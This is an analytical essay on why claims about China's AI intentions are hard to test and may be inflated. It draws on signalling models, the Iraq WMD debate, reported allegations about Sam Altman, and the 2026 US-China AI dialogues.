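Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled the opposite case in 1982, in which the speaker can't prove anything. In a simple example, a danger's size is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only an adviser knows the exact size. An official wants a response that matches the danger, while the adviser wants one that is 0.1 stronger.

The official can't believe exact numbers, because an adviser who expected to be believed would add 0.1 to every report. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official answers "low" with a response of 0.15 and "high" with a response of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. If the adviser instead wants a response that is 0.25 or more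 too strong, the official learns nothing from the report.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser knows the truth, and the official being advised knows how biased the adviser is. Listeners in debates about China are in a harder position, because an American executive doesn't know how much danger Xi would accept, and voters may not know what the executive stands to gain.

In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a similar problem in ordinary markets, that of *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after paying for them. A patient who recovers after a surgeon removes his appendix may never learn whether he needed the operation. Claims about a rival's attitude can be like this because acting on them removes the chance to test them. If the United States races on the grounds that China would never stop, nobody finds out what China would have done if the United States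 had paused. Advice to pause is easier to check afterwards, because if the United States follows it, China will either pause or carry on, though outsiders might still argue about why.

Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran an experiment in 2011 in which 936 people traded credence goods. Making sellers liable for inadequate service helped a great deal. Letting buyers verify which service they had received helped little, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Hardly anyone is liable for a wrong claim about China, so reputation has to be the main check on such claims.

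### When exaggerating pays

A simple formula shows why the timing of a penalty matters. Suppose a false claim earns its advocate a benefit b, and a public refutation costs the advocate c. Refutation comes at random, at a rate of λ per year, so the average delay is 1/λ years. Only a refutation within the policy window T counts, because after that the advocate already has the law or the contract. Inflating the threat then pays if

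b > c(1 − e^(−λT)).

The part in brackets is the chance of a refutation before the window closes. This table uses invented values of 1 for the benefit, 3 for the penalty and two years for the window.

| Average delay | Chance of refutation in time | Expected penalty | Does inflating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63% | 1.90 | No |
| 5 years | 33% | 0.99 | Just |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.29 | Yes |

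The penalty for a false claim that takes 20 years to refute would have to be more than ten times the benefit of making it to deter somebody from doing so. The same is true of a reassuring claim, such as a chip exporter's statement that Beijing would never endanger the world.

Hard-to-test claims can gain this advantage even if no advocate chooses them deliberately. If a hundred commentators each sincerely held a different false belief about China, those with easily checked beliefs would lose credibility within a few years, while the others could stay on television for decades. Audiences would end up hearing mostly the false beliefs that are hard to test.

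The formula leaves out the listener's suspicion. If officials discounted untestable claims as heavily as the official in Crawford and Sobel's model does, b would be smaller for those claims, and inflating them might not benefit the advocate even with a 20-year delay. How much the mechanism matters in practice therefore depends on how gullible the audience is.

### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (summarized in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). It reported that Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington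 an AI race*. When officials asked for his source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

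TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman called the profile "incendiary" in a long statement. The Decoder reports that he also admitted to mistakes, including being "conflict-averse". He doesn't appear to have answered the allegation about China specifically.

OpenAI disputed a related allegation. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 its executives had discussed a "countries plan" to play governments such as China and Russia off against each other, for instance by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma that "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous." According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI said the discussions were about cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says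 it reviewed documents showing that the plan was real and that executives dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Whatever the executives intended, a seller in such an auction would profit from each government's fear of the others, even if the fear was groundless.

Futurism writes that the official thought Altman had made up the Chinese project. But the official's quoted words describe only how Altman used the claim, and a person can believe a claim and still use it as a sales pitch. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, which a listener might have mistaken for something more dramatic.

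This was a claim about facts, though. A Manhattan Project needs a budget, staff and, for AI, an enormous amount of computing power, and intelligence agencies can look for all of these. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which it would have to do for a state project of this kind. (A congressional commission later recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" for the United States itself, according to *America’s Superintelligence Project* (2025).)

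Someone checking the recurring claim that China would never slow down has nothing comparable to look for. If an official asked an advocate for a source, the advocate might cite Chinese culture, Communist ideology or the logic of arms races, and the official couldn't send an agency to check whether any of these existed.

Yet the public learned of the official's doubts only about nine years after Altman reportedly first made the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers were mostly friendly and deferential when Altman testified at a May 2025 Senate hearing on beating China. A private briefing removes the protection that Milgrom and Roberts described, because opponents can't correct a claim they haven't heard, and only the officials could test this claim fairly soon.

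There is little evidence that advocates move from claims about facts to claims about attitudes when the facts go against them, though such a shift would support the mechanism. Altman, for example, was still talking about Chinese capability in February 2026, when he told CNBC that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

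Iraq offers a clearer example of such a retreat. When American weapons inspectors reported in October 2004 that Saddam Hussein had held no stockpiles of banned weapons before the 2003 invasion, President George W. Bush said that Hussein had still intended to make them. The inspectors had also concluded that Hussein hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so even this wasn't purely an evasion. To test the idea properly, a researcher would have to collect many advocates' statements from before and after a factual claim failed, and compare them with statements by advocates whose claims had held up.

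### Iraq, where checkable claims survived too

The rest of the Iraq debate is awkward for the mechanism. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four main claims that the Bush administration made to win support for the war:

- Hussein would attack Americans at almost any risk to himself.
- He was working with al-Qaeda and had helped with the attacks of September 11, 2001.
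- He was close to getting nuclear weapons.
- He had chemical and biological weapons.

Only the first is an attitude claim. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said afterwards that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on". If advocates avoided claims that others could refute, the administration should have concentrated on the attitude claim instead.

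Refuting the claims about Iraq also did little to discredit them. By spring 2002, the FBI and CIA had concluded that a supposed meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer never took place, but Vice President Dick Cheney called the report credible that September. In polls taken about a year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, and 36% that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks.

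The formula can account for this if the window is short. The administration began its public campaign in August 2002 and invaded seven months later, in March 2003. If analysts take an average of two years to settle a claim and the penalty is still 3, the expected penalty over those seven months is only about 0.76, so an advocate gains by inflating the claim.

The administration could also delay refutation longer, because it controlled the evidence. Kaufmann says it released part of an intelligence estimate before Congress voted on the war but kept forty caveats and dissents classified until July 2003. In a poll that month, 45% of Americans said they would be as likely as before to accept such claims from Bush, while 50% said less likely. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Debating Liberal Internationalism* says the war's architects kept their reputations "remarkably intact". If the penalty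 for exaggerating a threat is smaller than the benefit, advocates gain from it even when the claim is quickly refuted.

But anyone who picks the window and the penalty after seeing the outcome can make the formula fit almost any result, so Iraq is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't confirm it. Iraq also shows that making a claim checkable isn't enough to keep advocates honest.

According to Kaufmann, the claim about Hussein's attitude was the least debated of the four. None of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives at hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the administration's claims about his intentions, though none questioned the supposed nuclear threat either. An October 2002 intelligence estimate found that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction.

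The most influential case for the claim came from outside the government. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, called Hussein one of the most "reckless" and "risk-tolerant" leaders of modern history, mostly because of seven decisions Hussein had made between 1974 and 1993. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds little support for that description in any of them. Pollack thought Hussein had invaded Kuwait in 1990 ready to fight the United States. Kaufmann replies that American officials had said they had no obligation to defend Kuwait. He adds that eight days before the invasion, an American ambassador told Hussein that Washington had "no opinion" on his border dispute. On that reading, Hussein thought the risk was small, so he was mistaken rather than reckless.

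Pollack and Kaufmann's disagreement about the 1991 Gulf War shows how little a leader's decision can settle about whether he is reckless. President George H. W. Bush had warned Hussein against using chemical weapons and against destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Hussein burned the oil fields but used no chemical weapons. Pollack read the warning as a nuclear threat covering both acts and inferred that Hussein was willing to risk nuclear retaliation. Kaufmann cites the secretary of state, James Baker, who understood the nuclear threat as applying only to weapons of mass destruction, in which case it had deterred Hussein. Kaufmann interprets nearly every ambiguous episode as a sign that Hussein was cautious, much as Pollack interprets them as signs that he was reckless.

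According to FBI summaries released in 2009, Hussein told interrogators after his capture that he had risked American punishment by keeping inspectors out because he worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. If he was telling the truth, he acted more out of fear than recklessness.

Kaufmann gives a reason for the lack of debate that is unrelated to testability. A politician who says that a foreign enemy may not be hostile looks unpatriotic, so few politicians say it. Senator Bernie Sanders faced milder criticism of this kind in 2026, when conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he called for cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. An attitude claim may therefore persist because disputing it is politically risky, even when there is good evidence against it.

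The claim about Hussein's attitude also made the factual claims easier to accept. Before 2002 most experts asked whether the United States could contain Iraq's regional ambitions, and they generally thought it could. Once the administration had changed the question to whether Hussein would attack Americans, people who had supported containment had a new reason to support war. Kaufmann thinks the change also lowered the standard of proof for claims about weapons, since a man bent on attacking Americans would surely want them. Some officials argued in a circle, citing Hussein's hostility as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

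Kaufmann blames the failure largely on presidential power, because the White House controlled secret intelligence and had more of the public's trust than outside critics did. Ronald Krebs disputed this in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), an exchange between the two. Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) summarizes Krebs's view as being that the opposition could not win once the administration had decided on war, and connects this to "rhetorical coercion", a theory about speakers who leave their opponents with no acceptable reply. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both executive power and public fear after September 11 as explanations and argues that the war's opponents had a majority that fell silent in early 2002.

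The choice of remedy depends on whether Kaufmann or Krebs is right, and one war isn't enough evidence to decide. If Kaufmann is right, releasing more intelligence earlier could have changed the outcome. Krebs's account implies that better evidence would have helped little, because the people who needed to use it couldn't do so without losing the argument in other ways.

### Who gains from claims about China

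Many organizations gain if Americans believe a particular thing about China, and they don't all want the same belief.

| Who | What they stand to gain | Claims that help them |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and their investors | Lighter regulation, public money, limits on Chinese rivals | China will not slow down |
| Chip exporters | Sales in China and elsewhere | Export controls backfire; fear of AI is excessive |
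| Defense contractors | Military AI contracts | China is arming itself with AI |
| Campaign groups | Donations and the policies they want | China will surge ahead, or China would cooperate |
| The Chinese government | Fewer export controls, more say over global rules | China develops AI responsibly |

Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if lawmakers restricted facial recognition. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, according to Transformer.

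Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defense contractor, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive makes similar arguments, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies have a financial interest in such claims, though this doesn't prove that the claims won them the contracts.

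Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned ministers at a G20 meeting in September 2026 against fear-driven messages about AI and told them the worst outcome was to be "left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Governments that take his advice will probably need chips, which Nvidia sells.

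Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors about Chinese chip supplies. That is the competition Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. But neither company has much reason to dispute the premise that the United States is in a contest with China, since both use it to argue for their preferred policies. Campaigners for a slowdown and the Chinese government have the strongest interest in disputing it, but many American listeners discount both.

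Beijing can also have reasons to make conflicting claims. A reputation for caution weakens the case for export controls and makes foreign governments more comfortable with Chinese technology, but Washington could decide the controls are useless if China seems unstoppable. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, which is funded by Meta, a company that builds data centers. He claims that Chinese propaganda is meant to persuade Americans to stop building them.

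### Interested, insincere or wrong

A speaker can have an interest in a claim, believe it and be right. Wang had a commercial interest when he made his accusation about DeepSeek's chips, but a later estimate partly supported it. Transformer argues that AI companies have oversold the idea of a race, but accepts that some of its advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He soon launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which gain value if Americans build more of them for any reason. These investments are therefore good evidence that he expects an AI boom but weak evidence that he is sure of China's intentions, though he may well be sincere.

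A speaker's interest in a claim should affect how much weight their word carries. If an executive would say that China won't slow down whether or not it was true, the statement is little evidence, much like a government's safety speech, and a listener should look for other evidence. Concluding that the claim is false because the executive profits from it would be as much of a mistake as believing it on the executive's word.

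### Making advocates commit themselves

A dated prediction, such as "Beijing will refuse all foreign inspection of its largest data centers until the end of 2028," shortens the delay in the formula. But the advocate must also agree in advance to give up the claim if Beijing accepts an inspection. Otherwise, the advocate could call the inspection a trick.

Some of the best evidence that such commitments matter comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register publicly which result they would treat as the main one. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things about the trials changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

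A failed prediction doesn't always change the mind of the person who made it. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The prices fell, and Ehrlich paid but kept his general view. He had some reason to, because Simon would have lost the same bet in many other decades. A prediction about one inspection by a set date could also fail for reasons that have little to do with China's attitude to risk.

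Scoring many forecasts reduces the role of luck. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no forecast is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advocate thinks a Chinese refusal is 70% likely but announces 90%. The advocate's expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for announcing 70%, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

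The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over almost two decades and found that they did little better than simple rules such as predicting no change. The more famous experts tended to do worse, which suggests that audiences weren't punishing inaccuracy. In a later tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that about an hour of training improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6–11%. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, and nobody knows whether the same skill extends to predicting what China would do in a crisis a decade from now. Advocates can also refuse to take part, and one who does take part loses little from a slightly worse score if the forecast helps pass a law they want.

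Another remedy is to make advocates compare their claim with competing explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which an analyst lists several explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and gives most weight to evidence that fits some and not others. An analyst who used this method to judge whether an actor is reckless, unconvinced or fearful would see that fast AI development fits all three explanations.

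Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that students judged evidence on the death penalty more evenly when told to imagine that each study had reached the opposite result, whereas telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. But when David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave the same probability problem to intelligence analysts trained in Heuer's full procedure and to untrained colleagues, the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy much more. A table of hypotheses may be most useful to readers, who can see which explanations an advocate has left out.

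Disclosing funding gives listeners information about an advocate's interests, which the official in Crawford and Sobel's model had and real audiences often lack. Transformer discloses in its article on the race that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation has also funded two research organizations that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's policy of denying China advanced chips. Readers who know this still can't easily tell which way the funding would bias a writer.

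Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed in 2012 that funding disclosures affect trained readers. Doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials were less willing to prescribe a drug when they thought its manufacturer had paid for the trial. But they discounted rigorous trials as well as poor ones, so disclosure also made honest researchers less credible.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can also make the advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005 on an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When the experimenters told the estimators this, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the estimators had been warned. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

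## Whether a cautious state can prove its caution

A government that is careful with AI has good reason to want its rivals to know it, because they might then slow down too. A reckless government would also want its rivals to think it was careful. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether outsiders can tell two such governments apart, though usually in the context of war rather than technology. They ask whether one great power can be confident that another has peaceful intentions.

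### Rosato's pessimism

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that a state can almost never prove its intentions to others, because neither its domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to them. He is writing about plans to threaten or use force, so his argument doesn't directly concern attitudes to risk. A government that plans no wars could still be careless with AI. But outsiders look for evidence of intentions and of caution in the same places, such as speeches, institutions and past decisions.

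In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Rosato argues that outsiders have to infer a government's plans because only a handful of people know them, and those people can lie. A state's goals are a poor basis for inferring its plans. Historians have the archives and still disagree about whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and even a state known to want only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals. Shared ideology is no better a guide, in his view, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. He also doesn't trust democracy to restrain leaders, who can use their access to secret information to win support for the policies they want.

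A state's behavior is hardly better evidence of its caution. States seldom make deep arms cuts, because the cuts could leave them exposed. Their weapons rarely show whether they are meant for attack or defense, and governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI has the same problem, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. Joining an international institution proves little if the institution can't punish members who break its rules. A state's past is a good guide only while the same leaders pursue the same goals in the same conditions.

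Peaceful states may also mislead their rivals, for instance by acting tough to deter an attack. Even someone who knew a government's present plans would not know what it would want in ten years. *Intentions in great power politics* (Rosato, 2021) defends this view against cases that other scholars treat as examples of trust, including relations between Britain and the United States around 1900 and the end of the Cold War.

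### Four critics

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article a year later in *Correspondence*. Each of the four critics had developed a theory of how one state judges another, and these theories differ more than one might expect from their shared opposition to Rosato.

Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) concentrates on arms. A state that wants only security gives up less than an aggressive one does by limiting its forces or choosing defensive weapons, so a rival can learn about the state's motives from the choice. The rival learns little if defensive weapons look like offensive ones, or if restraint would leave the state open to attack. Glaser can therefore accept many of Rosato's examples without accepting that every situation is like them.

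Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that to reassure others, a trustworthy state has to find a gesture that is small enough for it to risk but too large for an untrustworthy state to copy. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev is the standard example. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Kydd thinks such steps gave Americans good reason to trust Gorbachev more.

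Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders judge a foreign government by how far its political principles are from their own. Similarly, John Owen argued in 1994 that liberals trust states they regard as liberal and distrust the rest. These judgments depend on the observer's perception. Americans who saw Britain as a monarchy in 1812 were more willing to fight it than those who saw it as a fellow democracy in the 1890s.

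If Haas and Owen are right, Americans will distrust China's Communist government however careful its AI policy is. Their theories are also better at explaining why people trust a government than at showing whether they should, since a one-party state could be very afraid of losing control of an AI system.

### Being sure and changing one's mind

Rosato asks whether a state can be confident of a rival's intentions, while Glaser and Kydd mainly ask whether evidence should change the state's estimate of them. Both sides can be right. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is cautious, then sees it do something that a cautious state is ten times as likely to do as a reckless one. The estimate should rise to 91%. The analyst has learned a great deal, but someone who requires 99% still won't be confident.

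Many decisions don't require certainty. The fearful actor in the earlier three-actor example stopped racing once it put its rival's chance of winning below about 53%. A government can also combine moderate trust with inspections, or accept a deal it could survive if the other side cheated.

This resolves perhaps half of the disagreement. The rest is about how often states take actions with a likelihood ratio near 10, and how long the resulting trust should last. Rosato thinks informative acts are rare because they are dangerous, a factual claim that Kydd disputes. A simple calculation gives some support to Rosato's concern about the future. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a government rethinks its attitude from scratch, after which it is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. The analyst's 91% then falls to 87% after one year, 74% after five and 64% after ten. A single informative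 act could therefore support a one-year pause much better than a permanent treaty, and a cautious government would have to keep proving its caution.

### What leaders notice

Good evidence is useful only if the people making decisions pay attention to it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, compared three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions:

- Observers watch costly political acts, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding organization.
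- Observers watch changes in the adversary's armed forces.
- Leaders and intelligence agencies watch different things. Leaders favor vivid information that fits their own theories, while agencies favor what they are organized to collect, especially counts of weapons.

She tested the accounts on American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. The evidence fitted the third account best. Personal meetings mattered particularly to leaders, who often ignored their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*.

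Yarhi-Milo also expects hawks to explain away even costly reassurance as a trick or a response to economic trouble, much as Dulles explained the Soviet troop cuts of 1956. Someone who reasons this way won't move from 50% to 91% after a costly act, and may not move at all.

Three cases are a small sample, and the account that did best was Yarhi-Milo's own. She didn't try to establish whether the observers were right. At least one, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, was badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon".

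President Trump met Xi three times between January and November 2026. If Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds, he will judge Xi largely from those meetings while his intelligence agencies count Chinese chips and test Chinese models. Xi could seem cautious in person and be reckless, or the reverse. To persuade both the president and the agencies, a cautious Beijing would need to do something he would remember and they could measure.

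### When an act costs enough

A costly signal of caution works because sending it burdens a cautious state less than a reckless one. In a hypothetical example, being trusted is worth 10 to either state.

| Act | Cost to the cautious state | Net gain | Cost to the reckless state | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a statement about safety | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Delaying a powerful model | 6 | 4 | 14 | −4 |

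Both states make the statement, so it tells outsiders nothing. Only the cautious one delays the model, so a delay would identify it.

The same delay hurts a cautious state less than a reckless one because the cautious state sees more benefit in it. Suppose each loses 14 in sales and influence. For the cautious state, a benefit offsets 8 of that loss, because its engineers get time to fix a danger it takes seriously. The reckless state sees no such benefit, and neither does a state unconvinced of the danger. Delaying would therefore show that a state was neither reckless nor unconvinced, but refusing to delay wouldn't show which of the two it was.

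A delay signals caution only while being trusted is worth between 6 and 14. If Washington offered to lift its chip controls in return for a delay, and this raised the value of being trusted to 20, the reckless state would delay as well. When the reward for looking cautious is large enough, a delay is no longer evidence of caution. The delay might still be worth having, since it makes the world safer whatever the state's motive.

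If trust were worth only 5, neither state would delay, so the absence of a costly signal is weak evidence of recklessness. Suppose cautious states send such a signal 30% of the time and reckless ones 3%. Not sending one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers the estimated probability that a state is cautious from 50% to only 42%.

Cheap talk can sometimes carry information too. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), models states that negotiate over security while they also cooperate on other matters. A threat is only words, but it may cause a wider breach in relations. That risk gives a state that doesn't care much about the issue a reason not to bluff, so a threat is some evidence that the state does care. In AI, the argument applies better to alarming statements than to reassuring ones, because promising to be careful doesn't risk such a breach.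 If Beijing announced that it would never slow down, it would be inviting tighter chip controls, and Americans could learn something from its willingness to do so.

### Why caution is hard to show in AI

Delaying a model removes little danger when its developer is behind, as when a Chinese model only matches one Americans released half a year earlier. The benefit of delay to a cautious state might then be 1 instead of 8, so delaying would leave it 13 worse off and it would release the model, just as a reckless state would. American developers already face the test of whether to delay their best models for safety. China's leaders won't face it in the same form until a Chinese laboratory has a model that frightens them.

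Export controls make it harder to tell whether a state slowed down by choice or because it lacked chips. Suppose again that a cautious state slows down 30% of the time and a reckless one 3%, so that a slowdown is 10 times as likely if the state is cautious. Now add a 40% chance that a chip shortage forces a slowdown anyway. The cautious state then slows down 58% of the time and the reckless one about 42%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. An analyst who began with 50% confidence that the state was cautious would rise to 58% after seeing a slowdown, instead of 91%. American chip policy may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it removes much of the evidence that could show whether China is cautious.

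China's purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip are similarly hard to interpret. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes "a paucity of orders" from China to an effort to develop Chinese chips. An American who knew only the number of orders might have concluded that China lacked money or had even decided to slow down.

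A state's restraint under pressure may also end when the pressure ends. Team B expected this of the Soviet Union, and some scholars see it in China's disputes with its neighbors. One of the four letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that Beijing's tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities. But clashes with neighbors are weak evidence for this, because a stronger navy makes the same confrontation less dangerous for China. Its government would therefore start more confrontations even if its attitude to risk had not changed.

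The remaining difficulty is that safety work often improves the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT more helpful. A reckless company would also pay for research like that, or for tests that stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, because both are good for business. Spending on safety is evidence of caution only to the extent that the money doesn't come back in sales. Giving up a profitable capability or letting a competitor go first is therefore stronger evidence.

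### The September agreement

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's summit with Trump in Washington that month, the two governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The US and China published almost identical texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said that both sides had agreed to it, but Beijing's text still uses "AI".

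Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would operate each end of the channel. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

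The channel addresses a real danger. CNN reported in September that an AI system had wrongly told American military analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. According to a commentary on the report on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, American forces were already preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the mistake. Even a government that would gamble on superintelligence doesn't want to start a war over a chatbot's error, so its interest in a hotline is weak evidence of its attitude to the risks of superintelligence.

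### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

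VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

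Despite the gap, Bessent may have described a real agreement, because leaders can reach an understanding that neither wants to write down. Xi had accepted a narrower version in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise is especially easy to make, because either side can later say it meant something else. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

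The Chinese and American militaries are both trying to automate more of their work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its enemies. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". He said he was open to reasonable regulation, though not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

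Each of these steps makes sense for a cautious state and for a reckless one:

| Step | Why a cautious state would take it | Why a reckless state would take it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an AI dialogue | To learn about dangers it may have missed | To look responsible and find out what its rival knows |
| Set up an incident channel | To keep an accident from starting a war | For the same reason |
| Promise human control of military decisions | It distrusts the machines | Its commanders want to stay in charge, and nobody can check |
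| Exchange testing methods | To catch dangerous behavior earlier | To make its own products more reliable |

The table applies equally to Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, his willingness to talk is partly evidence of what he believes about Chinese capability.

### Since Shenzhen

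The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed another AI dialogue for November 27. Neither government appears to have published any results by the start of December. ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026) reported that another body the two countries created in September, a working group on farm trade, met that same week. The Chinese commerce ministry's statement about that meeting wasn't very informative either, calling the talks frank, deep and constructive.

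Relations have since worsened. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing called the curbs "economic coercion". On November 30, American agencies warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused the agencies of smearing the country.

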